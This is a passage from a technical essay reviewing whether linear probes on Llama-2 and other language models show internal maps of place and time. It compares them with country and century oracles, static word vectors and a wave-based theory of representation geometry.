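A group holdout can distinguish between the two explanations. If we leave Norway out of the example, n is 0 for every remaining city, and ridge regression gives n a weight of 0. The probe then predicts 20.5° for Oslo, the average latitude of the four cities it was fitted on. But if the activations had a latitude direction, Oslo would lie further along it than Trieste, and the probe could place Oslo in the north without being fitted on any Norwegian city.

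Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out of the training data. They compared the proximity error on the left-out group with the error on the same group under the ordinary split, where some of its members are in the training data.

| Dataset | Group left out | 7B: included / left out | 70B: included / left out |
|---|---|---|---|
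| World places | country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

When a country is missing from the training data, the probe's error for it more than doubles but stays far below the 0.5 of random guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the objection. If country features were unrelated to one another, the probe would place every missing country at the training average, as it does Norway in the example.

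The remaining accuracy is coarse, however. An error of 0.164 means that about a sixth of the other predictions land closer to the target, while Europe accounts for about three in ten of the world places that Barenholtz analysed. The probe therefore tends to put a missing country in the right part of the world, but often far from its true position. In New York City, it places a missing borough only slightly better than chance.

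Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of the predictions show that the probe usually placed a country or state left out of its training data in the correct direction from the average of that data, but at the wrong distance. They concluded that the probe generalises to relative but not absolute position. On this reading, the model has its own coordinates, and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees, which requires examples from the region. They regard this as only weak evidence that the model learned the coordinates explicitly.

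Their caution is justified, because country features may overlap. The activations for Norwegian places could resemble those for Swedish and Danish ones, since texts about the three countries share many words and topics. A probe fitted without Norway would then place Oslo near Stockholm and Copenhagen because of this similarity, even if the model had no latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features whose boundaries differ from those of countries and decades could explain their results. Such a feature might mark Nordic or Mediterranean places.

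They also left out whole types of entity when fitting the probe. Llama-2 might have one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes and mountains, and the probe might add the two together. If so, a probe fitted without natural landmarks should fail on them. They never left out a type that makes up most of a dataset, so populated places always stayed in the world data and songs in the entertainment data.

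In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, from 0.173 to 0.203 for US places, from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York and from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The Spearman correlation for these works remained high, so the probe still ordered them well but shifted their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the shift to the different periods that the types of work come from.

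These results make separate coordinates for each type of place unlikely. They do not distinguish a map from country labels, because a feature for Norway that responds equally to Norwegian cities and lakes would pass the same test.

### What a country label alone would score

Barenholtz measured how much of the published scores group membership could account for. An oracle was given each place's true country and predicted the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while the probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both. The oracle therefore outscored the probe on the measure used for the original result, even though it predicts the same coordinates for Sicily and Trieste.

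For historical figures, an oracle given the century of death reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding, against 0.78 for the probe. This is almost entirely because centuries are so short, compared with the period of nearly 3,000 years, that only 0.4% of the variance in year of death lies within them. The probe's score does not show that the model sorts people by century, but it could hardly be higher even if the model distinguished the early years of each century from the late ones.

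To measure accuracy within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlated the remainders. In the example above, the latitudes of Palermo and Trieste become −4° and +4°, and a probe that predicts 42° for both gets no credit.

| Llama-2-7B | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² over all test items | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
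| Correlation within continents | 0.80 | 0.50 | |
| Correlation within countries | 0.35 | 0.23 | |
| Correlation within centuries | | | 0.12 |
| Correlation within decades | | | 0.02 |

Knowing the country is also enough to produce the fairly high correlations within continents, since the country oracle reaches 0.92 and 0.82 on the same test. Within countries, the correlations are 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, which correspond to about 12% and 5% of the variance. Barenholtz concludes that the probe's accuracy comes mostly from coarse sorting into countries and centuries.

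Work on where probes fail also suggests that country-level information matters. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the same kind of probe on models from very small ones to Llama-2. Among the Pythia models, probes tended to locate a place better if its country's name appeared more often in the training text. The place's population made no difference. The correlation was mild, and not significant in the smallest model. Godey et al. did not count place names themselves, because a name such as Fully, a Swiss town, would also match an ordinary English word. A place's own frequency might therefore matter more than its country's.

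### How well a blurred map would order places

Low correlations within groups are weaker evidence against a continuous timeline than they seem, at least for dates. If a model placed every historical figure on a continuous timeline but with large random errors, the real differences within a single century would be small compared with the errors. The order within that century would then be mostly wrong, even though the timeline wasn't divided into centuries.

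We can work out how low the correlation should be. Assume that the errors are about equally large everywhere and that the probe's predictions lean towards the average in the way a well-fitted regression's do. If w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be about

√( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) )

For year of death in Llama-2-7B, R² is 0.78 and w is 0.004, so the formula gives 0.12, which matches Barenholtz's measurement. For Pythia-2.8B, R² is 0.70 and the formula gives 0.10, which also matches the measured value. A blurred timeline would therefore produce the same weak ordering within centuries.

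Another of Barenholtz's results has the same explanation. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the person's true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94, even though this discards all ordering within centuries. Averaging many noisy predictions removes most of their random error, so R² would rise about as much if the probe had recovered a noisy timeline rather than only centuries.

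A study of dates on a finer scale also fits this account. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the release dates of the songs, films and books in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. The Spearman correlation was 0.87 from 1950 to 2020, but ranged from −0.11 to 0.31 within five-year windows. They concluded that the model captures broad order but not exact years.

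That describes the probe's precision correctly, but such low correlations do not imply that the model sorts works into periods. The probe's typical error was 7.3 years, longer than the five-year window. By the formula above, a timeline with errors of that size should give a correlation of about 0.17 within a window, and the 14 windows average 0.18.

Bai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly for the years in which 100 well-known people, among them Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe, had died. Its answers were correct about 91% of the time. These people are much more famous than most in Gurnee and Tegmark's list, so the comparison is loose. But a model that can output the exact year probably does not get it from a position on a line that is uncertain by decades. The model may store the exact year in some other form, or retrieve it only when a question calls for it.

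Newer models' answers about places show a similar contrast between coarse and fine knowledge. *GPSBench* (2026) tested language models on GPS coordinates and found good country-level accuracy, but city-level accuracy below 25% in every model. Shifting the coordinates by 10 metres to a kilometre did not change performance. Country labels would explain this pattern, but so would a map with errors of several hundred kilometres, because a location that imprecise usually falls in the right country but rarely in the right city.

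For places in Llama-2, however, the results fit the country explanation better. According to the formula, a map with evenly spread errors and an R² of 0.88 should give correlations within countries of about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The measured values are 0.35 and 0.23. The probe is worse at ordering places inside a country than its overall accuracy suggests, so national borders seem to have a special role in its predictions. The calculation is rough because errors are not equally large in all countries, but the gap for longitude is wide.

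### Leaving out continents and long periods

Barenholtz also repeated the group holdouts with much larger groups, fitting each probe on four continents and testing it on the fifth. The probes used layer 19 of Llama-2-7B. The table gives the median error in degrees.

| Continent left out | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
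| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 3 | 8 |

Across all five continents together, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. A negative R² means the probe's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average position for every place.

Some of the errors in longitude arise because the probe has to extrapolate. The Americas lie west of almost everything else, so a probe fitted without them has to predict longitudes outside the range of its training data. The same is true of much of Oceania, at the eastern end. Extrapolation does not explain the errors in latitude for Europe, because the training data included Canada, the United States and northern Asia, which cover nearly the same latitudes. The median error there was about the difference in latitude between Rome and Lagos.

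If Llama-2 had one prominent latitude direction that worked the same way on every continent, training the probe on four continents should have been enough to find it. The probe's failure to generalize beyond them suggests that it depends heavily on features tied to particular regions. A general direction may still exist, because ridge regression combines everything that predicts latitude in the training data, and regional features may predict it so well there that a weaker general direction gets little weight.

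For historical figures, Barenholtz cut the timeline into five blocks with equal numbers of people. R² averaged 0.19 when a block was left out of training, compared with 0.78 under a random split, but the errors differed widely between blocks. The three middle blocks, which together run from 1151 to 1814, had median errors of 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years of the random split. The error was 509 years for the earliest block and 337 years for the latest, which begins in 1815.

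The probe can therefore fill a gap in the timeline but cannot extend it. Its ability to fill gaps is also less impressive than it seems, because anyone who knew which block was missing could achieve a median error of only 50 to 60 years by always guessing the block's middle year.

These results and Gurnee and Tegmark's holdouts can both be right, because the tests leave out different things. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, probes performed well above chance on missing countries, and leaving out a century barely reduced performance. Barenholtz's test data contain 273 countries, so an average country accounts for less than 0.4% of the places, whereas the Americas account for about 30%. A probe fitted without Norway is still fitted on Sweden, Finland and Denmark, but leaving out Europe removes those neighbours too.

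Most centuries also have neighbours on both sides. Someone who died in 1350 probably resembles people from the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, and a probe trained on both will predict a date between them. The 2023 test on centuries is therefore mostly interpolation, and Barenholtz's middle blocks give equally good results. The poor R² comes from the two ends, where the probe has to extrapolate.

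Proximity error and R² also treat mistakes differently. If a probe trained without Norway places it at 50° north instead of 64°, it is wrong by about 1,500 km. The proximity error can still be low if the probe places few other locations closer to Norway's true position, whereas R² counts the full squared error. Gurnee and Tegmark also averaged over countries, so a small country with many close neighbours counted as much as Russia.

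The results are consistent with nearby countries, and neighbouring centuries, having similar activations. A probe can locate a group left out of its training data through that group's neighbours, but fails when the neighbours are left out too. This is more structure than unrelated country labels would give, but it falls short of a latitude direction that holds for the whole Earth. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B on continents and long periods, and acknowledges that larger models may generalise better. The tests on single countries show little sign of this, with an error on the left-out country of 0.164 for the 70B model and 0.170 for the 7B model.

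### What is left after removing the country

The best evidence for a finer map also comes from Barenholtz. Barenholtz subtracted from each place's activation the part that the country alone predicts, which is roughly the average activation of the training places in that country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations. A new probe fitted on the remainder had an R² of 0.01 or less.

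R² could not have been much higher, because only 3 to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. Even perfect ordering there would have given an R² of about 0.04. The correlation within countries is a better measure of whether geographic information remains. For latitude it rose from 0.35 with the original probe to 0.55 with the new one, and for longitude from 0.23 to 0.53. Pythia-2.8B improved even more, from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

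Llama-2's activations therefore contain much more information about positions within countries than the original probe extracted. The new correlations correspond to about 30% of the variance in latitude within countries, and slightly less in longitude. They are higher than the 0.48 and 0.42 that an evenly blurred map would give, so the original probe's weak ordering came at least partly from the probe itself.

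The three-country example suggests why this happens. Real features are not exactly 0 or 1. If the Norway feature is 0.9 for Oslo and 1.1 for Narvik, a weight of 64 puts the two cities almost 13° apart, and swapping the values puts Narvik south of Oslo. The probe needs the large weight to separate Norway from Kenya, which reduces its total error far more than ordering two Norwegian cities correctly. Once the differences between country averages are removed, a new probe no longer needs that weight and can use whatever distinguishes north from south within countries.

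No such hidden detail appeared for dates. The century accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the activations for historical figures, but removing it eliminated nearly all of the probe's R². The correlation within centuries barely changed, from 0.12 before the removal to 0.13 after it.

The ordering within countries cannot come from country labels, but it could come from labels for smaller areas. If the activations have features for Bavaria, Sicily and Texas, a probe can weight each by how far north it lies within its own country. Some place names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", already contain such a label. The new probe was also trained on places from the same countries it was tested on. A stricter test would fit the probe on all countries but one and check whether it orders the places in the missing country correctly. Labels for individual provinces could not produce that ordering,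 because the probe would have no training places in those provinces.

Gurnee and Tegmark would probably consider regional features compatible with their view. They conjecture that the model's own coordinate system is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which a place is a combination of its nearest reference points at several scales, and that larger models add more points and finer scales. Enough overlapping regions can fix a position quite precisely, but they amount to a map for the model only if later layers combine them into positions. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model combines them in the same way as a linear probe. A probe's score cannot test this conjecture, because the probe does the combining itself.

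## How much static word vectors recover without a language model

A program that only counted which words appear together could group places by country and region, because texts that mention Oslo also mention Norway, fjords and Bergen more often than texts about Palermo do. If a linear probe on such counts scored as well as a probe on Llama-2's activations, the Llama-2 probe's score would not show that the model had learned anything about geography beyond which words appear together.

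A static word vector represents a word as a fixed list of numbers, usually a few hundred, computed from which words occur together in a large collection of text. The word "Kobe" has the same vector in an article about the Japanese city as in one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, because the vector is not adjusted for the surrounding words. Any information a probe can recover from these vectors can therefore be learned from which words occur together.

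### From word counts to vectors

Suppose "Oslo" occurs near "Norwegian" 8 times and near "fjord" 2 times in a collection of text, while "Bergen" occurs near the same words 4 and 3 times. The two cities then have the vectors (8, 2) and (4, 3), whose cosine is 0.92. The cosine would be just as high if no sentence mentioned both cities.

With a full vocabulary, such vectors have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero, so practical methods compress them. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used an older method, latent semantic analysis (LSA). From a sample of the New York Times, they counted how often each of 53,263 words occurs in each of 35,299 paragraphs, and put the counts in a table with words as rows and paragraphs as columns. They took logarithms of the counts and gave less weight to words that occur evenly throughout the text. A matrix factorisation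 then found the 300 dimensions that best reproduce the table, and each word's coordinates on them became its vector. Because of this compression, "Memphis" and "Nashville" end up close together if both tend to occur with "Tennessee", even if they never share a paragraph in a small sample.

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, learns its vectors by prediction. In the version known as skip-gram, each word has one vector v for its role as the central word and another, u, for its role as a neighbour. The probability of finding word c near word w is

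P(c | w) = exp(v_w · u_c) / Σ exp(v_w · u_k)

where the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors until the words that really occur near w get high probabilities. Two cities with similar neighbours need similar predictions, so they get similar vectors. GloVe, another common method, fits the products of the vectors to the logarithm of how often two words occur together.

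### Maps from text before Llama-2

Louwerse and Zwaan applied LSA to samples from three newspapers and calculated the cosine between the vectors of every pair of 50 large US cities. They then used a standard algorithm to place the cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together. Depending on the newspaper, one axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, and their averaged marks correlated with the true coordinates at 0.81 and 0.83.

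These correlations are modest, but nothing was fitted to coordinates. The algorithm received only similarities, so it could not distinguish a map from its mirror image. A probe avoids this problem because its training labels specify which way is north. The psychology study *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) discussed the same limitation but still argued that geographical maps do not strictly require any spatial computation.

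Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so LSA may have grouped cities by state name. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occur within a few words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

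Trained probes recovered much more from word vectors than raw cosines did. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used skip-gram vectors from 100 billion words of news to predict facts about 1,645 cities and 260 countries. Their probe computed a weighted sum and passed it through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For cities outside the training data, the distances between predicted positions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances. For the cosines between the raw vectors, the absolute value of the correlation was only 0.45. For countries, the probe's correlation was 0.49.

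The probe also predicted international dialling codes well, since these follow world regions. Its error in placing a country in the ranking was about 12% of the list's length, compared with 27% for always guessing the average. The probe did worse than that baseline on ISO country numbers, which run roughly in alphabetical order. It also did worse on countries' founding dates, although only about 60 countries had one on record.

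Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a penalised linear map from word vectors to positions on a globe with 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The mean error was 1,437 km for LSA and 2,604 km for GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. For most kinds of vector, the map placed about nine in ten cities within 2,500 km of their true positions. Most of the very large errors came from cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe, Bismarck and Montgomery.

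In the first direct comparison with language models, static word vectors did better than most of them. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed Word2Vec and five language models from 2018 and 2019 for the positions of 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, Word2Vec had a mean error of 3,447 km, and only the larger version of BERT did better, at 3,077 km. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error of all six, 2,612 km. Fitting the linear probe to shuffled coordinates gave an error of about 6,900 km, so all six contained some geographic information, but Liétard and colleagues called the amount "limited".

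Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the earlier studies of word statistics "only consider a few hundred well known cities and obtain fairly weak correlations". They attributed Liétard and colleagues' result to the small size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B.

The reply applies to Louwerse and Zwaan and to Konkol and colleagues, who used 440 cities, but not to Gupta and colleagues, who used more than a thousand cities and found a strong correlation. The point about well-known cities is fair, though. Gurnee and Tegmark's list also contains lakes, railway stations and small towns, about which far less text exists, so we can't infer from the older scores how well word vectors would do on it.

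### Word vectors on the names used for Llama-2

Barenholtz made the comparison that Ruder had asked for in 2023. An earlier version of the study used only 100 world cities, and GloVe reached an R² of 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude. Barenholtz argued that the small sample probably made the comparison conservative, because a probe with more training data could extract more. The revised study used Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures, and the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.53 because word vectors do worse on a broad list of places than on prominent cities.

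The revised design closely matches the original. Barenholtz used the original split of names into training and test sets, fitted the same kind of ridge probe, and scored every representation on the same 6,690 places and 7,316 people. The GloVe vectors have 300 numbers per word and were trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire text. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors.

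| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, lookup-table entries averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word associations alone therefore account for about half the variance in both coordinates and dates. GloVe is a fixed table of word vectors and performs no computation, so an R² of 0.5 on these names is not evidence of a world model. Evidence for anything beyond word associations has to come from the difference in R² between GloVe and Llama-2.

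Llama-2's R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher than that of static word vectors, and the gap remains clearly above zero when Barenholtz resamples whole countries or centuries. Llama-2's own lookup-table entries, also static, score only about as well as GloVe and Word2Vec when averaged over a name's tokens, so most of the advantage must arise in the layers. Much of the advantage consists of sorting names into the right country or century.

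These static scores also underestimate what associations can provide, because averaging word vectors ignores word order and cannot resolve ambiguity. For example, the average for "Iowa's Dallas County" mixes in associations with Dallas, Texas.

### The words behind the signal

To find out what a probe on GloVe might rely on, Barenholtz took about 16,000 frequent words, leaving out country names and similar terms. Barenholtz calculated the cosine between each word's vector and the vectors of 33,500 places, then correlated each word's cosines with the places' coordinates.

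The vectors for places farther east tend to be closer to those for British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Places farther west tend to be closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", words tied to American universities and cities. Places farther south tend to be closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and the tropical disease "dengue". The words closer to northern places are a mix of academic words, such as "theorem", and names of companies and politicians. Barenholtz does not try to interpret this mix. The strongest correlations are about 0.45, but they were selected from a search through thousands of words, so they are examples of the signal and not a measure of its strength.

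The spellings show how a probe can recover longitude from text that never mentions it. English-language writing about India or Australia mostly follows British conventions, and writing about Ohio follows American ones. A probe that gives "centred" a positive weight for longitude will usually be right, but it relies on information about who writes about a place.

The geographic signal is spread widely enough that most of it survives without the dimensions that best capture country names. Barenholtz deleted the 20 dimensions that best capture 68 country names from every place's vector and refitted the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 when the deleted dimensions came from random words of similar frequency. For longitude, the drops were 0.091 and 0.055. Country names mattered most among the categories tested. Deleting the dimensions for words such as "north" and "south"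 lowered R² no more than deleting random ones.

### Vectors for entities instead of words

A language model can often work out from a full name which place or person it refers to, whereas averaged word vectors cannot. To see how much of Llama-2's advantage lies there, Barenholtz turned to a tool that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, extended the skip-gram method so that it trains on three prediction tasks together:

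- from a word, predict the words near it;
- from an entity, predict the words around links to its article;
- from an entity, predict the other entities whose articles link to it or receive links from it.

The city of Kobe and Kobe Bryant have separate vectors, each learned from the contexts in which that entity appears. Like word vectors, these entity vectors are fixed after training.

The next table covers only the test names with an entity vector, 5,984 places and 4,707 people.

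| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
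| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the entity vectors' R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's and higher than Pythia's. For coordinates, it matches Pythia's and is about 0.11 lower than Llama-2's. Training on Wikipedia accounts for some of the improvement over GloVe, since Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors also beat GloVe's. The larger improvement, from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude, comes with the switch from averaged word vectors to entity vectors.

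The median errors for places favour the language models much more clearly. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the entity vectors', and Pythia's is less than half, even though Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R² scores. Large errors weigh heavily in R², so Pythia's many close predictions must be offset by some very bad ones. The bad ones are probably for names that Pythia confuses with another place or barely recognises, which cannot happen with entity vectors. R² alone therefore overstates how similar the entity vectors are to a language model.

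The comparison also gives the entity vectors two advantages. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer the identity from a few tokens. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that, once we know which entity a name refers to, fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance.

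That claim needs a qualification, because the associations are not only between words. The third training task uses Wikipedia's network of links, which editors built by hand, and an article on a village usually links to its district and country. In Yamada and colleagues' tests, the vectors' agreement with human ratings of how related two entities are fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when the links were left out. They also released English vectors trained without the links, and a probe on those would show how much of the 0.79 depends on the links.

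Probes with similar scores on a random split can still differ in how well they generalise. When Barenholtz tested probes on blocks of the timeline left out of training, those trained on language models did somewhat better. R² was 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, compared with −0.27 for the entity vectors and −0.11 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe failed. The entity vectors did about as badly as Llama-2 on longitude (−0.68 against −0.64) and less badly on latitude (−0.03 against −0.22).

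### Removing what static vectors predict

Similar scores do not prove that two probes rely on the same information. Barenholtz therefore tried to subtract the static information from the activations. Write S for the table of static vectors and A for the table of activations, with one row per name in each. Ridge regression on the training names finds the matrix B that best predicts A from S. The activations then split into two parts:

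A = SB + (A − SB)

The first part is what the static vectors predict, and the second is the remainder. This split doesn't use coordinates or dates. A new probe is then fitted on the remainder.

The predicted part contained a third or less of the variance in Llama-2-7B's activations, but removing it lowered R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 on coordinates and from 0.78 to about 0.3 on year of death. Pythia's scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.29.

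Barenholtz ran two controls. The first tested whether removing any large part of the activations would harm the probe, by removing random directions that held the same share of the variance. The second tested whether the regression itself did the damage, by repeating the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong name. The probe's performance hardly changed in either control, so the original drop in performance depends on the information the static vectors contain about each particular name.

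The size of the drop adds little information beyond the earlier scores, because it follows almost entirely from them. The remainder is roughly uncorrelated with the static vectors, so a probe on it cannot recover the variance in latitude that GloVe explains. Adding the static vectors to Llama-2's activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so together they explain about 0.88 of the variance. The remainder should therefore score about 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 for latitude. The same subtraction for both coordinates, with GloVe and Word2Vec, gives 0.31 to 0.41, close to the measured range. Even a model with a perfect map would drop to about 0.53 after the removal of GloVe's part, so the low scores are not evidence that Llama-2 stores its geography as word associations.

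Adding static vectors hardly helps, and this result is more informative because it means the activations already contain nearly all the geographic and historical information that a linear probe can get from averaged word vectors.

Both kinds of vector carry country and century labels, so Barenholtz also ran the test after removing the part of the activations that those labels predict. Removing what the static vectors predict beyond the country lowered Llama-2's correlations within countries from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing random directions of the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For people, the already weak ordering within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

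Averaged word vectors therefore recover some of Llama-2's finer geography, but not most of it. This part of the comparison most favours the view that the model learned more than associations between words. However, averaged word vectors may be a weak stand-in for those associations, and a removal based on entity vectors might take out more.

Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, so the gap could be wider for larger models. The 70B model's R² on world places is only slightly higher than the 7B model's, but its precision within countries, which hardly affects R², could have improved more.

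Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot establish that a language model has a model of the world, but does not conclude that language models lack one. The study leaves out the evidence from individual neurons and interventions. Static vectors offer no comparison for that evidence, because a table of word vectors has no later layers that could use a latitude direction and no next token that would change if someone altered that direction.

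## Why a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation

A weighted sum can recover a date even when the vectors for different dates do not lie on a straight line. Suppose a model placed the years from 1900 to 2000 evenly along a half circle, with 1900 at the bottom and 2000 at the top. A probe that uses only each point's height predicts the year with an R² of 0.99. A nonlinear probe could add only 0.01, about as little as it added on Llama-2's activations, so neither score would reveal the curve.

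Static word vectors form curves of this kind. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape of these curves from word counts, and the derivation also explains why a linear probe works so well on them.

### From word counts to waves

The theory starts with how often two words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. Write P_ij for that pair's share of all such pairs, and P_i for the overall share of word i. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M has the entries

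M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

The product P_i·P_j is the share we would expect if the two words occurred independently. M_ij is 0 when they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and never more than 2.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that methods like Word2Vec approximately factorise M, meaning that the products of the word vectors reproduce its entries as well as the number of dimensions allows. Each principal component of the vectors is then an eigenvector of M, a pattern of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales.

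Karkada and colleagues then assume that M_ij depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space:

M_ij = C(distance between i and j)

Months have a property called translation symmetry, which means that moving two months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change how strongly they are associated. For example, April is as strongly associated with June as September is with November.

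Under this assumption, the eigenvectors are waves. Multiplying a pattern by M replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of all the months' numbers, and the weights depend only on how many months away each one is. A pattern that rises and falls once a year still does so after this averaging, and its peak stays in the same month. Only its height changes. If x is a word's position on a loop that runs from −1 to 1, then

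Σ_j C(|x_i − x_j|) · cos(πn·x_j) = λ_n · cos(πn·x_i)

for a wave that completes n cycles around the loop, and the same holds for sines. The vector of a word at position x is therefore, apart from a common factor,

[a₁cos πx, a₁sin πx, a₂cos 2πx, a₂sin 2πx, …]

where a_n is the square root of λ_n. If C falls exponentially with distance on a scale σ, then a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), so slow waves are the largest. The first two components place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

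The result is slightly different for a timeline because it has two ends. The components alternate between sines and cosines, and their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. The years then form an open curve with ripples.

### A straight line made of waves

To predict x from these vectors, a linear probe has to build the function f(x) = x out of waves. Between −1 and 1, the recipe is

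x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The cosines drop out because they have the same value at x and −x. If the words are spread evenly, x has a variance of 1/3. The sine of frequency n has an amplitude of 2/(πn), so its variance is 2/(π²n²), or 6/(π²n²) of the total. The first sine explains 61% of the variance, the second adds 15% and the third 7%.

| Frequencies included | R² | Components needed on a loop | Components needed on a map |
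|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 6 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 20 | 316 |

A map requires more components because its waves run in every direction. Only the north-south waves are needed to predict latitude, but waves of the same length in other directions are just as prominent, so a probe restricted to the top components must include them too.

Karkada and colleagues prove that, with R frequencies, the unexplained share of the variance is at most 6/(π²R). For five frequencies the bound is 0.12, and the true value is 0.11. As the number of components r grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/r on a line and 1/√r on a map. Halving it therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

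The error falls this slowly because the positions −1 and 1 are the same point on the loop, but the probe has to predict −1 on one side of that point and 1 on the other. A timeline has no such jump. According to the formulas for an open curve, the first sine alone explains 95% of the variance in the year if σ is half the timeline's length.

Predicting the vectors from the year works much less well. With the same σ, a linear function of the year accounts for only about 43% of the variation in the vectors, and the rest is due to the curve's bends. A probe can therefore recover the year almost perfectly even when most of the variation in the vectors is not linear in the year. Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar gap in wide untrained networks, but here the gap comes from the statistics of the text.

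The curve may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on a few principal components of Llama-2 could order names well but not yet predict their values accurately. The first sine of an open curve would have this effect because it puts most years in the right order but squeezes together those near the ends.

### Months, years and US states

To test the assumption of symmetry, Karkada and colleagues used word counts from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The association between two months fell roughly exponentially with the interval between them, whichever months they were, and the same held for years. The word vectors computed from these counts put the months on a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 on an open, rippled curve. The curve has small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others.

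The month circle was missing "May", which the researchers left out when they computed the components because it is also a common verb. This ambiguity also affected Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When the researchers gave the model only the names of months, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. A theory of pair counts cannot explain this use of context, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation of the theory.

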